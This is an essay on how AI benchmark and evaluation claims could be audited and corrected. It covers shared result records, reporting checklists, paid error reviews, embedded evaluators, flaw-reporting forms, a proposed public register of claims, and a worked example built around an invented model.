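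Outsiders who find faulty questions in a public benchmark have to persuade its owner to correct them. Epoch AI didn't face this problem when it corrected FrontierMath after an AI-assisted audit, because it owned the benchmark and had already decided to act on the results. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind *Fantastic Bugs*, told Stanford HAI that the reaction from benchmark developers had been "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

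## What AI evaluation would need: records, access, payment and a duty to answer

Benchmark developers can put off fixing reported errors, and companies can put off correcting wrong scores they have announced, because nothing obliges them to reply. Outsiders now have better tools for inspecting evaluation claims, and a few programmes pay people to look for errors, but no one sets a deadline for the responsible party to answer.

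### Records that outsiders can inspect

Two people can test the same model on the same benchmark and get very different scores. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one evaluation harness and 48.8% with another. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can compare such scores without knowing how each was produced. They have designed a shared format for recording results and opened a public collection on Hugging Face that anyone can contribute to.

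Each record shows who ran the test, which model they used and through which service, what settings they chose, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the item-level results. Free programs convert the output of three common harnesses into the record format, and a validator checks every submission. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

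Most of these records have large gaps, and 98% don't say which service ran the model. A few huge leaderboards account for much of that. But even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, on average only 27% of records name the service and 23% give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The project accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise have to reject most existing results.

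The team also showed that item-level results can reveal when two runs used different questions. It reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, and compared its scores with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, both runs had 1,000 questions with identical ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. An update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample.

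On another benchmark, a model called Pythia officially scored zero because the harness recorded its answers as blank. Pythia began each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, its score was low but above zero. Anyone who saw only the official total would have blamed the model.

A developer already has these files and could publish them for very little, but recreating them is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating 230,000 of the collected runs would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the model, with a middle estimate of about $1 per run. These figures exclude AI agents and repeated attempts, which would add a lot to the cost.

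The main objection to publishing item-level results is that they can reveal the questions in a private benchmark like FrontierMath. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing each mark with a fingerprint of the question instead of the question itself. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. Outsiders could then compare two runs item by item and spot questions that strong models unexpectedly fail, though they still couldn't check the answer key. Batzner and colleagues already use fingerprints to match questions between runs, but publishing them without the questions is a new suggestion.

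### A checklist for model reports

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report published alongside a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, how they were marked, the exact model version, and which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

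Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before the standard. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, and the companies could comment on the results.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. The reports met a much smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google's never met more than 5 of 19. The companies could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another's practices.

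Details such as which version of a test was used can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

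Some details of these tests could help someone make a weapon, so the standard gives credit if a third party vouches for what a developer leaves out. The checklist measures only disclosure, so a developer can meet every criterion and still have a bug in its scoring code. The standard also doesn't cover the mathematics and coding scores that lead most product announcements, although those would be easier to document because they involve fewer secrets.

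### Protection for people who test models

Checking a claim sometimes requires testing the model, which may break the developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people for research done in good faith, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The paper cites a 2021 report that Missouri had threatened to sue a journalist who found a security flaw in a state website.

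Developers can reasonably worry that people with bad intentions will call themselves researchers, so someone has to decide what counts as good faith. This decision matters most for tests that try to make a model do something dangerous. A person who reruns a mathematics benchmark is unlikely to need the protection.

For critics of evaluation claims, the bigger risk may be a lawsuit over what they publish, like the one against the Data Colada bloggers. A developer could extend its promise to cover criticism that is backed by evidence and corrected if it proves wrong. An honest company would give up little by doing this, but the promise wouldn't stop an individual researcher from suing.

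### Paying people to look for errors

Most critics work for nothing and choose their own targets. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern instead pays experts to check influential psychology papers, much as software companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. University of Bern's *ERROR* gives it a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs from February 2024 to January 2028. The process has five steps:

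1. The team picks a widely cited paper and asks the authors for permission, data and code.
2. It finds a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest.
3. The reviewer checks the data, code, statistics and citations.
4. The authors respond, and the team decides how serious any errors are.
5. The team publishes the review.

According to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 that grows with the seriousness of the errors. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Paying authors for a clean result gives them a reason to take part, though 250 francs is little compensation for a retraction.

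The programme had trouble getting started. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers but had authors' agreement for only 17. Malte Elson, who leads the programme, reported in *The ERROR project* that the team had published four reviews by July 2025, and that one of them found an error affecting a core conclusion. To meet its plan of about 100 reviews in four years, the team would have had to publish more than three a month from then on.

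We can't infer much about psychology as a whole from one serious error in four papers. The sample is tiny, and authors who volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than those who don't reply to the invitation.

The first review also shows how hard it is to find every error. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked a tenth of the studies that Jan Wessel had summarised in a 2018 paper, and found minor errors. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of them. They found more mistakes but also made some new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. The official record stayed unchanged despite the paid review and Wessel's cooperation, because the journal's editor decided that no correction was necessary.

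The ERROR team has applied for money to expand into AI research. The fees would be affordable. Reviewing each of the 139 model releases that Baack and colleagues counted in 2025 once, at the full fee of 1,000 francs, would cost 139,000 francs. That excludes bonuses and the computing power reviewers would need.

AI programmes could improve on ERROR by choosing claims at random where the questions and results are already public, since reviewers don't need the developer's permission to check them. A random sample would give the first decent estimate of how many claims are wrong. It would also include obscure claims that no volunteer would choose to review. This suggestion wouldn't work for claims whose evidence is private.

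Open bounties, which anyone can try to collect, attract many invalid reports. The security company Sophos, which offers rewards of up to $80,000, writes in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that it has always received more invalid reports than it would like and that AI has made this dramatically worse. The developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026. ERROR avoids this problem by choosing its reviewers, and an AI programme should probably do the same.

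Other proposals would pay for repeating a result or make it compulsory:

- Hüffmeier and Kühner (2024), in *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, want journals to advertise perhaps a fifth of their new findings for replication. Teams would compete by submitting plans, and the journal would commit to publishing the winner's results before anyone knew them. Publishers could add grants of about €3,000. The idea is untested, and the losing teams would have wasted their work.
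- *The illusion of peer review [Part 2/2]*, a blog post, proposes that researchers reproduce a paper under review at one conference before they can submit their own work to the next. A reader asked who would have the computing power and pointed out that the schedule is already tight. The post suggests that the original authors could supply the computing, but then the people being checked would control part of the check.

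The marketplace would suit AI evaluation better. Rerunning a simple benchmark costs much less than repeating a psychology experiment, and a benchmark's owner could advertise the scores that most need rerunning. Compulsory reproduction would produce far more checks, but many would come from people who just wanted to get them done.

The Medical Evidence Project has a $900,000 start-up grant to look for statistical inconsistencies in high-impact medical publications, according to Dreger's *How to spot errors in medical research publications*. Concentrating on a few important papers is a sensible use of limited money, but it can't show how common errors are in ordinary papers.

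### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside critics cannot detect some errors, however much anyone pays them, because only people with access to a company's systems can confirm which version of a model produced a score or whether the training data contained the test questions.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

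OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses who examines it.

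Under these limits on publication, a redaction might remove the one setting that explains a surprising score. If criticism of a score is delayed by two months, many customers will already have chosen a product because of that score, though the same delay might be harmless for a study of long-term risks. Companies could agree in advance never to redact or delay certain facts about a published score, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the number of leaked questions. Neither company is known to have promised this.

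### Telling the right people

Someone who finds an error still has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting options, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

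A flaw can also affect several companies' models. The companies rarely share reports with one another, so the person who found the flaw has to fill in a different form for each company.

Longpre and colleagues built a free alternative, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It first asks a few questions about the type of flaw, then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are required. It can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or the reporter can download the report and send it privately. A demonstration version is online.

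Reporters wanted a short form and companies wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, so the designers had to balance the two. To reproduce a flaw in Claude, for example, Anthropic would need to know the model, version and mode, and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product.

FLARE-AI is meant for flaws that cause safety problems, security problems or other undesirable effects when people use an AI system. A wrong benchmark score doesn't fit that description very well. It would be useful to add a separate category for evaluation claims, with fields for the exact claim, the part that is wrong, the evidence and the correction requested. The evidence field should be compulsory, because making reports easier to file will also attract more bad ones, many of them written by AI.

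### A conference track for refutations

The largest machine learning conferences have no procedure for attaching a correction to a paper they have accepted. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that these conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where referees would review criticism of earlier papers. They based the idea on the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021 because it had received too few papers on those subjects.

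Referees would judge a critique by four standards. It should be rigorous, with evidence others can verify. It should address something substantive, such as a central claim or method, rather than a minor detail or a dispute over credit. It should be constructive and avoid attacking people. Finally, it should be significant, which depends on how influential the original paper was and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

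The track would need some special rules. Referees would check that the original authors knew about the objections and had a chance to respond. Referees might also have to know who the critic is, since the evidence could include public exchanges between the two sides. The conference would link the critique to the original paper, as journals do with errata.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections, one of which is that conferences already publish important critiques in their main tracks and have even given one a prize. They reply that such papers are harder to get accepted because referees are often indifferent to the work being criticized and occasionally have a connection to it.

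They give more weight to the worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and rely on the four standards to keep those out. The remaining objection is that a refutation can itself be wrong. For this they suggest strict standards, perhaps with several rounds of exchange between critics and referees, and say the original authors should probably have a special role in the review.

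The original authors know the work best and are most likely to notice a critic's mistake, but they also have the most to lose from a critique. They should be able to answer it but not block it.

The track would be well worth trying, and the proposal includes a pilot. But it would miss most errors in AI evaluation because it covers only papers, and companies announce most of their scores in blog posts. Its significance requirement would also exclude smaller errors that should still be fixed, such as a wrong answer key that shifts a few scores by a point. A dated notice can correct small factual errors more quickly, without a new paper.

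### What changed in OpenAI's announcement

A register would have recorded the edits that OpenAI made to its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared the archived copies for *Fortune*:

| Score in the announcement | First copy, 3 September | Later that day | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of invented answers | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of invented answers | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
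| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%. All the FrontierMath percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41, the size of the private part of Tier 4, so Astra had apparently solved 40. Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 36 to 32 and then to 34, so Astra's lead grew from four problems to eight, then fell to six.

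OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

This explanation is plausible for some of the changes, such as the small rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. It is less convincing for Fable's drop of almost ten points, although that is only four problems on such a small test. Readers also can't tell from it which cause applies to which number. OpenAI was more specific about ExploitBench, saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

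The changes did not all favour Astra. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained one to two points on a medical benchmark. Two Stanford researchers told *Fortune* that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. The archived copies can't show whether OpenAI did that, because they contain the scores but not the reasons for changing them.

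Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the late changes, since test settings often shift in the days before a launch. But he wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

### A public register of claims

A public register could make such reports routine. No organisation runs one for AI evaluation claims, and the design here is a suggestion, though it borrows several working parts. Every important score in an announcement would get a page showing:

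- the claim in the company's own words, including any comparison with rivals
- the model version, benchmark version, harness, settings and number of attempts
- a link to the item-level results, or a statement that they are private
- every version of the score, with the time of each change and the reason for it
- open disputes, with the date by which the company should answer.

The page with Astra's rate of invented answers would have three versions. OpenAI would have had to name a cause, such as a new run or a different model version, next to the change from 4.2% to 2% and again next to the change back. A reader could then tell an honest correction from a search for a better result, or at least ask a more precise question.

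*Every Eval Ever* already has rules for correcting and disputing records. Contributors can't edit a record once the project has accepted it. To correct one, they add a new record, and the old one stays in place with a pointer to its replacement. The maintainers can mark a record as retracted, with a brief reason, or as disputed, but they won't decide which of two valid tests is right. Batzner and colleagues reported that no one had yet disputed a record, so nobody knows how well the rules will work when someone does.

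These rules have no deadline for a reply. A register could give a company seven days to acknowledge a dispute and 30 days to answer it. The company could accept the correction, reject it with evidence, or ask once for more time and name a date. If it did none of these, the page would show how long the dispute had gone unanswered. Thirty days is demanding but realistic for a scoring bug. The makers of Reflection 70B took about a month to publish corrected scores, while medical journals took a median of more than three years to decide complaints about suspect clinical studies.

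The register could pay an independent reviewer to decide questions of fact, such as whether the scoring code counts blanks as correct, much as the ERROR team judges how serious an error is. It should leave other arguments open, such as whether a test measures reasoning, and show both positions.

Running it might not take many people. Suppose each of the 139 model releases of 2025 had contained ten scores worth registering, and someone disputed one score in 20. That would be 1,390 pages and about 70 disputes. At ten minutes per page and six hours per dispute, the work would take

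1,390 × 10/60 + 70 × 6 ≈ 650 hours a year,

or less than half of one full-time job. The six hours are what a microbiology journal spent on each image problem in a published paper. A hard dispute could take much longer, and legal advice would probably cost more than the staff.

Companies might still refuse to take part, and nobody can force them to without a law. Benchmark owners and leaderboard operators can put some pressure on them by declining to list scores that aren't in the register. This works only if the operators of the big leaderboards act together, because otherwise a company can advertise its place on whichever leaderboard has the weakest requirements.

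Rivals could also abuse the register by filing dozens of weak complaints before a launch. Its operators could reject complaints without evidence and publish how many of each critic's past complaints were right. Critics who need to stay anonymous could build the same record under a permanent pseudonym.

The hardest problem is that openness attracts disputes. If a company publishes its model's answers to 500 questions, critics can check each one, but if it publishes only a score of 90%, they can check almost nothing. A register that displayed only disputes would therefore make less open companies look better. It would have to display missing settings and item-level results just as prominently, so that readers didn't mistake a lack of information for a clean record.

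### Putting the correction where readers will see it

A correction on a separate website will not reach most people who rely on a score. Separately published replications had the same problem in psychology. Hüffmeier and Kühner want journals to put a badge on any paper that someone has tried to replicate, pointing readers to the result. In AI, leaderboards are the obvious place for notices, and some already carry them. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and publishes dated lists of its changes to FrontierMath.

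A register could supply such notices automatically. Each score would have a permanent address, and any leaderboard that displayed the score would also fetch its current status. If a company corrected a score from 90% to 84%, every participating leaderboard would update overnight and show a short note with the old figure. This is also a suggestion. Its main weakness is that a mistake in the register would spread just as fast, so corrections should probably wait until the company has answered or a reviewer has confirmed the error.

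Model reports need a similar rule because companies reuse old scores when they compare a new model with earlier ones. A company should take those scores from the register on the day of publication and give the version number. Old reports are harder to fix because many are PDFs that people have already downloaded and quoted. The best a company can do is add a notice to the download page.

### One claim from announcement to correction

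Consider again the invented company that announced that its model, Larch, had scored 90% on the 500 questions of ChemTest, ten points above the nearest rival. Suppose that all the arrangements are in place:

| Day | What happens | Does the arrangement exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company announces the score and publishes item-level results in a shared format | The format exists, and using it is voluntary |
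| 0 | The register opens a page with the score, settings and comparison | Suggestion |
| 2 | The register picks the claim at random for a paid check | Paid checks exist in psychology; choosing AI claims at random is a suggestion |
| 9 | The reviewer finds 30 blank answers that the scoring code marked as correct | Possible now, if the results are public |
| 10 | One form sends the report to the company, the benchmark's owner and the register | A demonstration exists for safety flaws; including scores is a suggestion |
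| 14 | The company acknowledges the report | The deadline is a suggestion |
| 24 | The company accepts the error, and version 2 of the score replaces version 1 | *Every Eval Ever* has rules for replacing records |
| 25 | Leaderboards show the new score with a notice | Some leaderboards post notices by hand; automatic updates are a suggestion |
| 40 | A critic alleges that Larch had seen some of the questions in training | Anyone can do this now, but a public list of open disputes is a suggestion |
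| 65 | An evaluator inside the company confirms that 60 questions were in the training data | Two companies have such evaluators; using them for this is a suggestion |

The company can fix the first error by marking Larch's existing answers correctly, without running it again. Larch loses 30 of its 450 points and drops to 420, or 84%. The benchmark's owner re-marks the rival's answers with the same repaired code and finds five blanks there too, which takes the rival from 400 to 395, or 79%, and cuts Larch's lead from ten percentage points to five.

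The leaked questions are harder to deal with. Larch got 57 of the 60 right and the rival got 47. Without those questions, the scores are

- Larch: (420 − 57) / 440 = 82.5%
- Rival: (395 − 47) / 440 ≈ 79.1%

That leaves a lead of 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points if the two scores are independent, so Larch may not be better.

The company objects that the rival may have trained on the same questions, and that it is unfair to remove them only because Larch's training data was open to inspection. Since nobody outside the rival company can check, the register keeps 84% as the score on the full test, shows 82.5% beside it, and leaves the dispute open. It also keeps the company's statement that Larch reasons as well as a graduate student, with a note that critics think ChemTest mostly measures recall.

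If the company had published only the total, the reviewer on day 9 would have had nothing to examine. The register would show 90% with the item-level results marked as missing, and the blank answers would still count as correct.
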